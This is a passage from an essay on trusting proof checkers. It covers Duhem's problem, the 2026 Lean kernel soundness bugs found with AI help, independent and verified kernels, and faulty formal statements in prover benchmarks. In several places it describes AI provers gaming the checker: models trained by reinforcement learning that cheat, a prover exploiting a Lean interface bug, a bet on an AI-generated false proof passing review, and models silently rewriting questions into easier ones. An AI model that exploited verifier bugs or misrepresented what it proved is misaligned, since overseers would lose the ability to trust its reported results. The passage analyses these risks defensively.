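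The consistency of the theory is harder to isolate this way, because two kernels that correctly implement an inconsistent theory will both accept its false theorems.

### Is running a proof checker an experiment?

Duhem's argument is about experiments, so one might doubt that it applies to mathematics. Whether a file contains a valid proof is a mathematical question, and no experimental result changes the answer. Kang and Kim take this view of checking, which is why they see no problem of fit for a pure theorem.

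But people learn the answer by reading the output of a machine. Duhem wrote that a physicist always has two sorts of apparatus in mind, the actual one of glass and metal and an idealized one to reason about. The same distinction applies to a kernel. One can think of it as a mathematical function that assigns a verdict to every file, and logicians can prove theorems about that function. The printed verdict comes from a physical processor, and one has to assume that the processor behaves like the function, even when the theorem being checked isn't about the physical world.

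Philosophers began to argue about this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. There are infinitely many maps, so Appel and Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, too long for any human to work through by hand, and had a computer check them. This took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

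Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the theorem a new kind of mathematical knowledge. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification rests on reason alone and a posteriori if it rests partly on experience. Mathematics had been the standard example of a priori knowledge. But the case for the four-colour theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs are reliable, and Tymoczko thought people could learn this only from experience, as they do with any piece of laboratory equipment. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his conclusion that computers introduce "empirical experiments into mathematics".

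Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. In his view, mathematicians want a proof they can survey to be sure it is correct, and a computer gives them another way to be sure without changing the concept of proof. Swart (1980) also held that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them, though he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

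Tymoczko's argument faces a further difficulty. A mathematician who works through a forty-page proof relies on her eyesight and on her memory of earlier pages. If relying on a fallible physical process makes a proof empirical, most long proofs were empirical before there were computers.

Tyler Burge took up this comparison in 1998. He distinguished two kinds of warrant for a belief. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, a person has a justification when she can cite good reasons for the belief, but she can have an entitlement without being able to cite any. Burge thought people are entitled to rely on memory in a long calculation, and similarly entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented to them as true, including one printed by a computer. In his view, seeing the printout is part of how they get the knowledge but not part of what warrants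 it, so the knowledge can still be a priori.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem because Appel and Haken's program automated human forms of mathematical reasoning. They think a large language model is different because its workings are too opaque to describe that way. But they argue that attaching a proof checker can restore a priori knowledge, even if nobody understands the model or can survey its proof, provided the checker automates human ways of checking proofs. This would cover Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis.

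*The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* makes the defence without appealing to entitlement. It concludes that none of the arguments from the reliability of computers, possible errors in programs or the supposed experimental element shows that such proofs fail to be a priori.

Burge's account doesn't remove the auxiliary assumptions, though it seems right about ordinary practice, since nobody tests a calculator before each use. The entitlement holds only by default, so it lapses when someone has a specific reason for doubt, such as a report of a kernel bug. A faulty processor could also print a false acceptance, whether or not the resulting belief counts as a priori. Running a checker is enough like an experiment for Duhem's argument to apply when someone is deciding whether to trust the verdict. Duhem said much the same of physiologists who use thermometers, whose readings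 depend on the theory of heat even if their own subject doesn't.

Treating the run as an experiment also shows which repetitions are worth doing. Running the same program again on the same proof may catch a temporary hardware fault, but it will repeat any mistake in the program. Running a checker that someone else wrote on a different type of machine tests both the assumption that the hardware worked and the assumption that the program is correct.

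### Sharing out the blame

Under the weak thesis, logic does not determine where the blame lies, but some ways of assigning it may still be more reasonable than others. Bayesian philosophers of science treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives, which lets them divide the blame between a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions.

Take a program that is 70% likely to be correct. Its test suite rejects correct programs 20% of the time, perhaps because some expected outputs are wrong, and it rejects wrong programs 95% of the time. If the suite rejects the program, the probability that it is nevertheless correct is

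(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.14/0.425 ≈ 33%.

Among 1,000 such programs, 700 are correct and 300 are wrong. The suite rejects 140 of the correct ones and 285 of the wrong ones, so about a third of its 425 rejections are mistakes. It accepts the other 575, of which 560 are correct, so acceptance raises the probability that a program is correct from 70% to 97%.

The result depends a good deal on the starting figures. In the following table the suite always rejects 95% of wrong programs.

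| Probability that the program is correct, before testing | How often the suite rejects correct programs | Probability that the program is correct, after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 2% |
| 70% | 20% | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 55% |
| 99% | 20% | 95% |

In the last row, a rejection is much more likely to come from a fault in the tests than from a fault in the program. This is why experienced programmers tend to look at the test first when old, reliable code suddenly fails.

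Jon Dorling applied this method to Duhem's problem in 1979, using an episode from nineteenth-century astronomy. John Couch Adams had shown that Newton's theory did not fully account for a slow change in the moon's motion. Astronomers could have blamed either the theory or the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption one of 0.6. Given his estimates of how likely the observation was under each alternative, the theory's probability stayed at about 0.9 and the assumption's fell to 0.003. Dorling's calculation therefore gives an explicit standard by which astronomers were reasonable to keep Newton's theory, where Duhem could appeal only to good sense.

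Michael Strevens gave a general formula in 2001 for cases in which the evidence affects a hypothesis only by showing that H and A are not both true. The new probability of H is then

P(H) × (1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A|H)),

where P(A|H) is the probability of the auxiliary assumptions if H is true. For the program above, let H be that it is correct and A that the suite accepts it if it is correct. With P(H) = 0.7 and P(A|H) = 0.8, the formula gives 0.14/0.44, or about 32%. The small difference from 33% arises because the suite passes 5% of wrong programs. A rejection therefore carries slightly more information than that H and A are not both true, and Strevens's condition doesn't quite hold.

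Rejection by a second test suite can be further evidence that the program is wrong. If the second suite has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, two rejections reduce the probability that the program is correct to about 9%. If the second suite's author copied the expected outputs from the first, the second rejection adds no evidence and the probability stays at 33%.

None of this refutes the weak thesis, because logic does not supply the probabilities. Two programmers who start at 70% and 99% will reach very different conclusions from the same rejection, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which starting probability was right. The error rates are easier to agree on, because someone can run the suite on programs already known to be correct or wrong and count its mistakes. But knowing which programs are correct takes another checker or a careful reader, and relying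 on either brings in further auxiliary assumptions. For the consistency of Lean's theory, there is no comparable set of test cases. Logicians can point to long use and the absence of any known contradiction, but turning that into a probability takes the kind of judgment that Duhem called good sense.

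## Proof checkers: does acceptance mean there is a proof?

People have tested soundness harder than any other assumption about proof checkers, partly because a single accepted proof of a falsehood refutes it. In the summer of 2026, several people working with AI models produced proofs of falsehoods that Lean's official kernel accepted. Two bugs in nanoda, the main independent checker, were found in the same weeks.

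### From source file to kernel

Someone who wants Lean to confirm the fourth sum in the supervisor's table could write this line:

`theorem fourth_sum : 1867 + 3275 = 5142 := by decide`

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. The text after it names a tactic, a small program that tries to build a proof. The tactic `decide` works on statements that a calculation can settle.

Lean first elaborates the line, turning it into an expression with nothing left implicit. The elaborator works out that the numerals stand for natural numbers, looks up what `+` means for them, and runs the tactic. The output is a proof term, which records every inference in a minimal formal language.

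Every expression in this language has a type. The type of 5142 is the natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel computes the type of the proof term by fixed rules and compares it with the theorem's statement. If they match, the kernel accepts the proof.

Two types can match even when they are written differently, because the kernel treats expressions such as 1867 + 3275 and 5142 as equal by calculation. Its test for such equality is sound but incomplete, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes, so the kernel can reject a valid argument until its author spells out more steps.

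Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the Automath proof-checking project in the late 1960s, wanted proofs that a small, simple program could check. A proof assistant built this way satisfies the de Bruijn criterion. The elaborator, the tactics and any AI model that wrote the file can all be faulty, because the small checking program, called the kernel, checks the finished term whatever produced it. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe Lean's kernel as around a couple of thousand lines long.

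This lets strangers and machines work on the same proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. They wrote some of the proofs by hand and got many from automated provers. No moderator could have read them all, so the project required contributors to submit their mathematics in Lean, where the kernel could check it.

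### What the kernel relies on

The kernel is the smallest part of the trusted base. It is a compiled program, so its users also rely on the compiler, the runtime that manages its memory, and the processor. In April 2026, someone testing a verified program found a bug in that runtime (jmason.ie, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026).

Lean relies on GMP, a widely used external library, for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), older versions of GMP contain bugs that can, in rare cases, lead Lean to unsound results. Lean's portable Linux releases used one of those versions until August.

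An author can enlarge the trusted base further for speed. With `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself, which can be slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel doesn't check that result, so anyone who relies on the theorem also relies on Lean's compiler to preserve the meaning of the code.

Acceptance does not always mean there is a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Lean, caused by a function that extracts a piece of a text string. When the requested piece is one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Together, the two results give a contradiction, from which anyone can derive Fermat's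 Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug here. It accepted the proof because the proof included an extra axiom, which Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed.

Compiling a Lean file also runs code from the file. Lean lets authors write their own tactics and notation (metaprogramming), and a malicious author can use this to tamper with the process running the kernel. Kevin Buzzard says in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

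Comparator is a tool for checking proofs in untrusted files. According to a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user states the theorem in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator then replays the submitted proof through the kernel to certify that it proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms. The user doesn't need to trust any of the proof's own code. But if the proof term itself can trigger a bug in the kernel, comparator won't catch it either.

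### Proofs of False

`False` is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Any other statement follows from it in one step, so someone who gets a proof of `False` past a checker can get any theorem past it.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. It found none in Lean's official kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that an exploit would have to get past every independent kernel at once. Finding none in Lean is weak evidence that its kernel was free of bugs, though, because only one model had searched, and within four months people using newer models were finding bugs that had probably been there all along.

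The first of these fixes, on 22 July, addressed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed a malicious metaprogram to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reasonably played down the danger, because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already more direct ways to subvert the check. Comparator was not vulnerable.

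Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. Kumar's file passed Lean's kernel and also nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

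De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. For each such definition, the kernel generates a matching principle of induction. In some complicated definitions, where a type appears inside another type, the kernel dropped certain arguments from its internal version and never checked them, so they could contain a false proof. Lean's elaborator would have caught the mistake, but Kumar's file sent the definition directly to the kernel.

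Nanoda did check those arguments, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug: it didn't check a type's name when a proof extracted one component of a structure. Kumar's file contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, placed where Lean didn't inspect it. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

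On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the exploit worked even through comparator, and advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

A disproof of Collatz was bound to attract suspicion, because mathematicians have tested the conjecture extensively and most expect it to be true. Readers would have had less reason to look for a bug if the same trick had been used to prove something plausible.

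Lean's developers then asked for help looking for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialized in cybersecurity and found several others in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists the repairs and identifies two bugs that could affect people using comparator alone, the Collatz bug and one other.

Selsam and OpenAI's internal models later found three more ways to prove `False`. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0, which came out on 14 September, describe all three, but users could already get the fixes in a patch from 21 August.

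One flaw involved the kernel's equality test. Because the test can miss equalities, it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel recorded the equalities it had confirmed and chained them together, so the result of a test could depend on which tests had been run before. The chained equalities were true, but a crafted file could exploit the changing results to make the kernel generate a faulty induction principle.

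Another bug concerned what Lean treats as a proposition. Lean counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone read data out of a proof. Otherwise two equal proofs could yield 0 and 1, and 0 would equal 1. In some cases the kernel failed to determine whether an expression was a proposition and treated it as a non-proposition, when it should have rejected the file. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

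The last was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted proof could make the count overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory.

| Fault | Fixed in | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in an inductive type (the Collatz case) | 4.32.2 | Yes, in an outdated version with a second bug |
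| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | No |
| A wrong answer about what is a proposition | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Overflow in the runtime's reference count | 4.33.1 | No, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

This record doesn't fit well with either of the two simple reactions to Lean-checked papers that Buzzard describes. Some people think that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct, and others think that bugs and cheating models make the check nearly worthless. According to the Lean Language Reference, the last three faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for a development that only elaborates its own code. A mathematician checking her own argument therefore has little to fear from them, but they matter to someone who rewards a model for every accepted proof, since the model may produce the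 inputs that nobody writes by accident.

### Does a second checker settle the matter?

Lean may accept a file because it contains a proof or because it exploits a bug. If a second kernel rejects the file, a bug becomes the more likely explanation. Hindustan Times gave the usual argument for using a second kernel, which is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

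If two checkers accept false proofs at rates p₁ and p₂, and their failures are independent, they both accept a false proof at a rate of p₁p₂. Two checkers that each accept one false proof in a thousand would then both accept one in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

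Working separately doesn't prevent this, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given the mathematics a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The probability that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If versions failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be only (E[θ])². The variance of θ is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in every other case joint failures are more common than that. Suppose that programmers have a one in ten chance of error on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and never get the rest wrong. Each version then fails on an average of one input in a thousand, and two versions fail together on one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the rate under independence.

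Knight and Leveson's figures come from student programs for one problem, so they don't provide a rate for Lean's kernels. But kernels also have hard parts, and inductive types appear to be one of them. The people who write kernels also read each other's code. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a separate kernel written in Lean, but its treatment of inductive types was hardly independent. It was a port of the official kernel's, so lean4lean had the Collatz bug too.

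These rates apply to inputs that arrive at random. They stop mattering when a person or model is searching for a false proof that both checkers accept, because the searcher needs only one, however rare such proofs are among ordinary files. In the Collatz case, the two bugs were unrelated, but they could still be combined because one left a place where anything could go and the other made nanoda accept something that should not have been there.

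De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to get past both kernels. That was a fair conclusion on 1 August, given his condition that users keep both kernels up to date. Three weeks later, the developers disclosed the mistake about propositions, a single bug that had let a proof past both kernels. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug.

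So a second kernel has been worth running. Nanoda rejected most of the false proofs that the official kernel accepted, and lean4lean would probably have rejected another. De Moura's point in March that an exploit must beat every kernel at once is still correct, but it only describes how much work an attacker has to do. The Collatz file was probably enough to get past three kernels, since lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel.

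### Kernels with proofs of their own

Another answer is to prove that the checker is sound. Kumar had done this before he published his disproof, as one of the developers of Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. The developers' proof extends to the machine code that the computer runs, so users don't have to trust a compiler. But HOL Light has a simpler logic than Lean's, and Candle cannot check Lean proofs.

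Similar work is under way for Lean. Carneiro has been formalizing Lean's type theory and proving that lean4lean implements it. His proof did not yet cover inductive types when the Collatz bug appeared, and de Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* on 15 October that Lean 4.35.0 includes con-leche, a kernel with a finished proof. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are mathematical objects of which all the accepted statements are true. `False` is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if the program runs as written and the set theory is consistent. Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and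 executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, the kind that caused most of the trouble that summer. It does not rule out the overflow in the reference count, because con-leche is written in Lean and uses Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. An error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. Knight and Leveson's findings are a reason to be careful with that claim, but compilers and runtimes built by different people for different languages are less likely to share errors than two kernels written from the same reference code.

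The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so an undiscovered bug in that kernel could in principle have led it to accept a bad proof. But the error would have to be an unlucky accident or a deliberate exploit, and anyone can recheck the proof with a kernel that shares neither code nor runtime with the official one.

In Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs the official kernel and four others on a development, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory is corrupted. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the present way of running external kernels won't cope with developments of that size. A very large proof might then get only one check, and untrusted AI systems tend to write the largest proofs.

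### Testing the kernels against one another

People can also test kernels as they test other software. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of exported proofs, some genuine and some deliberately bad, with results for each submitted kernel. Lean's developers added the Collatz exploit to it as a permanent test.

Lean's *Checker "kiota"* gives the results for one entrant, a kernel that someone wrote from scratch in Rust.

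| What a kernel should do | Tests | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 97 | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Accept | 150 | 147 | 0 | 3 |
| Either | 30 | – | – | 0 |

Rejecting every one of the bad proofs would show that a kernel doesn't have the faults people have thought of so far. The tests could not have included Nanoda and Lean's shared mistake about propositions until someone found it.

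Kiota accepted 14 of the thirty test files that have no required answer and rejected the other 16, and the arena counts all thirty results as acceptable. Some of these files concern equalities that one kernel may find and another may miss, so two kernels can disagree about a file even though neither has accepted a falsehood. A person therefore needs to look into any disagreement. It would help to have an agreed specification of Lean's type theory that did not depend on what the official kernel accepts.

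The more kernels there are, the harder it is to get an invalid proof past all of them. De Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of hundreds of thousands of lines with their own checkers. An attacker who has never seen a checker can't tailor a proof to its bugs, but could still exploit a common misreading of the type theory, because such misreadings tend to lead separate teams to the same mistake.

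### A bet on the next false proof

In 2026 a formal-methods researcher with a background in security bet $256 that a false Lean proof would fool experts within a year. Someone who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative took the other side. The researcher wins if an AI-generated proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it in the Lean community's online forum, and nobody then discovers that it is flawed for at least 48 hours. The loser gives the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

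They both think people will find more soundness bugs and expect some model to use one to cheat. They disagree about how long experts would take to notice.

The researcher first argues that companies want training tasks whose answers a program can check, that theorem proving is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. A trained prover has already exploited a bug in Lean's interface. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its staff found all the bugs they reported by looking for them, or discovered some when a model in training exploited them. He doesn't expect human reviewers to help much, because code can be very hard to read. Attackers have also got around security proofs by exploiting the physics of memory chips, which proofs about the software don't cover.

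The Lean programmer is betting on the defenders' tools. An attacker's proof must end up as an exported file that can't run code, and experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. An exploit that gets past the kernels may still behave oddly under some other inspection. For instance, the elaborator immediately rejects the bad definition in the Collatz file when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. A text search can also find many of the commands that a malicious metaprogram needs, because they are distinctive.

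His argument is strongest for short proofs. He concedes that it may not hold for an exploit buried in a very large development, and the first Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis were both that large. Forty-eight hours isn't long for a file of that size. The Collatz file is also weak evidence for him, because its conclusion gave experts a reason to look for a bug. However, the bet predates any evidence of how well routine checking with verified kernels works, and such checking should make it harder for the researcher to win through a kernel bug.

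The terms also let the researcher win if the formal statement is subtly wrong, even if its proof is valid, so a win for him would not by itself show that a kernel had failed. The programmer admits that he has thought less about the possibility of a wrong statement.

### Consistency and Gödel's theorem

Even if a kernel has no bugs, the theory it implements could be inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed Gottlob Frege that Frege's system for deriving arithmetic from logic was inconsistent. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory, distantly related to Lean's, that had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in it. Lean avoids Girard's contradiction by arranging its types in an infinite hierarchy of levels, in which no type contains itself.

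The 2026 bugs were of a different kind. De Moura stressed that the Collatz case was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The main evidence that the theory is consistent is a result Carneiro published in 2019. He constructed a model of Lean's theory in standard set theory plus axioms asserting that certain very large sets exist. If that set theory is consistent, so is Lean's theory. Most mathematicians who have an opinion think the set theory is consistent, partly because they have a clear picture of the sets it describes.

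Con-leche's proof assumes the consistency of a set theory too, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem explains why it couldn't simply drop that assumption. If someone proved in Lean, with no extra axioms, that an ideal kernel accepting everything Lean's rules allow never accepts a proof of `False`, they would have proved the consistency of Lean's theory within that theory. Gödel's theorem rules this out unless the theory is inconsistent.

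Gödel's theorem gives no reason to suspect that Lean's theory is inconsistent. It applies equally to the weakest theories of arithmetic used for ordinary number theory, and few people worry that those are inconsistent. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a kernel accepts only what its rules allow. That is a claim about the program, so Carneiro can prove it in Lean for lean4lean without showing that the rules are consistent. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to eliminating the kind of bug that Kumar exploited.

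Consistency also doesn't guarantee that every theorem is true. If standard set theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when someone adds the axiom "standard set theory is inconsistent". The enlarged theory then proves the false statement that standard set theory leads to a contradiction.

Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't have this problem, because each of its cases is a finite check, and the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of the same form. Nobody has found such an equivalent for the Collatz conjecture, which says that for *every* starting number there is *some* number of steps that leads to 1. A consistent theory could in principle disprove it even if it were true. Carneiro's model interprets Lean's natural numbers as the natural numbers of set theory, so if a bug-free kernel accepted a disproof of Collatz, the disproof would hold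 in that set theory too. Anyone who still believed the conjecture would then have to reject what that set theory proves about whole numbers.

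## Formal statements: is the proved claim the intended one?

A bug-free kernel running a consistent theory can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, but it has no access to the informal claim that the statement is meant to express, which may be a sentence in a textbook or an idea in the author's head. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim is a misformalization. A better kernel would not detect this error, because it would still lack the informal claim.

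### A theorem that approves the dropped carry

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether ignoring a carry does any harm. In one column of an addition, let d and e be the two digits and c the carry coming in, which is 0 or 1. The correct digit to write is the last digit of d + e + c. Someone who ignores the carry writes the last digit of d + e. The trainer formalizes the claim that these always agree, using "mod 10" for the last digit:

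for all whole numbers c, d and e, if 0 < c and c < 1, then (d + e + c) mod 10 = (d + e) mod 10.

She wanted the condition on c to cover both possible carries, so she should have written 0 ≤ c and c ≤ 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof works because the two conditions on c contradict each other. Since c is a whole number above 0, it is at least 1, so it cannot satisfy c < 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the equation.

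The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the statement is vacuously true: no values satisfy its conditions, so none can make the equation fail. But the statement therefore applies to no column of any addition, and the same conditions could also be used to prove that the two digits never agree. With the condition corrected, the claim is false. For example, in the thousands column of 1867 + 3275, c and d are 1 and e is 3, so the correct digit is 5, but the supervisor writes 4.

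Even when every condition is right, a convention can make a formal statement differ from the intended one. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib supplies values where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, as does the square root of a negative number. On the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. "Some real number x has 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but Lean accepts a proof of it with x = 0. Conversely, an author who forgets about zero might write "Every real number x has x/x = 1", which is unprovable in Lean because 0/0 is 0.

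### How statements go wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, looking for faults like these. Its examples cover most of the ways a formal statement can differ from the intended claim.

An author can leave out a hypothesis. One competition problem in the CombiBench collection concerns 997 points in the plane. The midpoint of each pair is colored red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal claim was false and no prover could have solved it. A later version added the requirement.

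Hypotheses can also contradict one another. Another CombiBench problem is about an infinite word that repeats itself, with N as the length of its shortest period. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N and counts as a period, since every word matches itself when shifted by zero places. No word satisfied the hypotheses, so a prover could have proved this formal version of a hard olympiad problem in a few lines by deriving the contradiction.

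Symbols in a formal statement can have the wrong definition. A problem in the FormalMath collection compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains M. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative number, so b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. N then becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, and M contains N instead.

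The Lean version of one ProverBench problem leaves out a definition. In a formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, the letter u should stand for y − 2x, but the Lean version lets u be any integer. The informal problem was also wrong. The source had swapped u and x in the formula, which should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so a faithful translation would have reproduced the mistake.

A formal claim may be true and relevant but weaker than the intended one. One 1983 olympiad problem is to prove that an expression in the sides of a triangle is never negative and to determine when it is zero. A widely used version in miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems, contains only the inequality, so a prover can get full marks without determining when the expression is zero.

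Finally, a proof may depend on a statement that nobody has proved in Lean, as with the three axioms behind Axiom Math's extension of the Riemann Hypothesis. The placeholder `sorry`, which marks a missing proof, has the same effect as an axiom. Lean's command for listing axioms reveals both. But an author can write the unproved theorem into the statement as a hypothesis. The list of axioms then looks normal, and only someone who reads the statement will notice that the result is conditional.

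### The benchmark audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers in Lean to search for faults on a large scale. Some look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove from the surrounding hypotheses that the operation is safe, for instance that the denominator isn't zero. If the attempt fails, the checker reports a finding. Others search for values that refute the theorem, or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

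The checkers were run on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 entries in total, and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 had a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. The table gives the results for some of the versions.

| Benchmark version | Problems | Findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
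| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, second edition | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The totals can't be read as error rates, because seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so the same fault can count several times, and one problem can trigger several checkers. Most findings are also only warnings, since a division without a guard, for example, may be harmless. The proven faults are more informative, but more than half come from ProverBench. It has 208, most of which are presumably among the 199 uses of axioms or `sorry` that the checkers flagged there. FormalMath has 141, or about 2.5 per hundred problems. The true number of faulty statements is probably higher, because the checkers don't compare the formal statement with the informal problem and so can't detect that a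 translator left out half of it.

Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults that made them impossible to prove, corrected the statements by hand, and tried two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weak statements raise scores, and the provers' pass rates fell when the researchers switched from the original ProofNet to the corrected version. A prover's score on a benchmark with both kinds of fault can therefore look plausible even when it partly reflects those faults.

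### Erdős problems solved in the wrong form

Thomas Bloom maintains a database of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, many of which are still open. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT to explain known solutions and Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, to formalize them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this worked for about ten problems with little human help. Aristotle also proved the formal version of Problem 124 by itself, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The same kind of work revealed a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a mistaken condition in Problem 480, which required m to be nonzero instead of n.

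Aristotle's proof of the weaker Problem 124 was valid, but it was so trivial that it revealed the fault in the statement. A capable prover will often find the loophole in a weak statement before anyone relies on it. But if a misstatement makes a hard problem only somewhat easier, the proof won't be trivial enough to reveal the error.

A model can also introduce the error itself. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without proving that the two are equivalent. He prefers models that show their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

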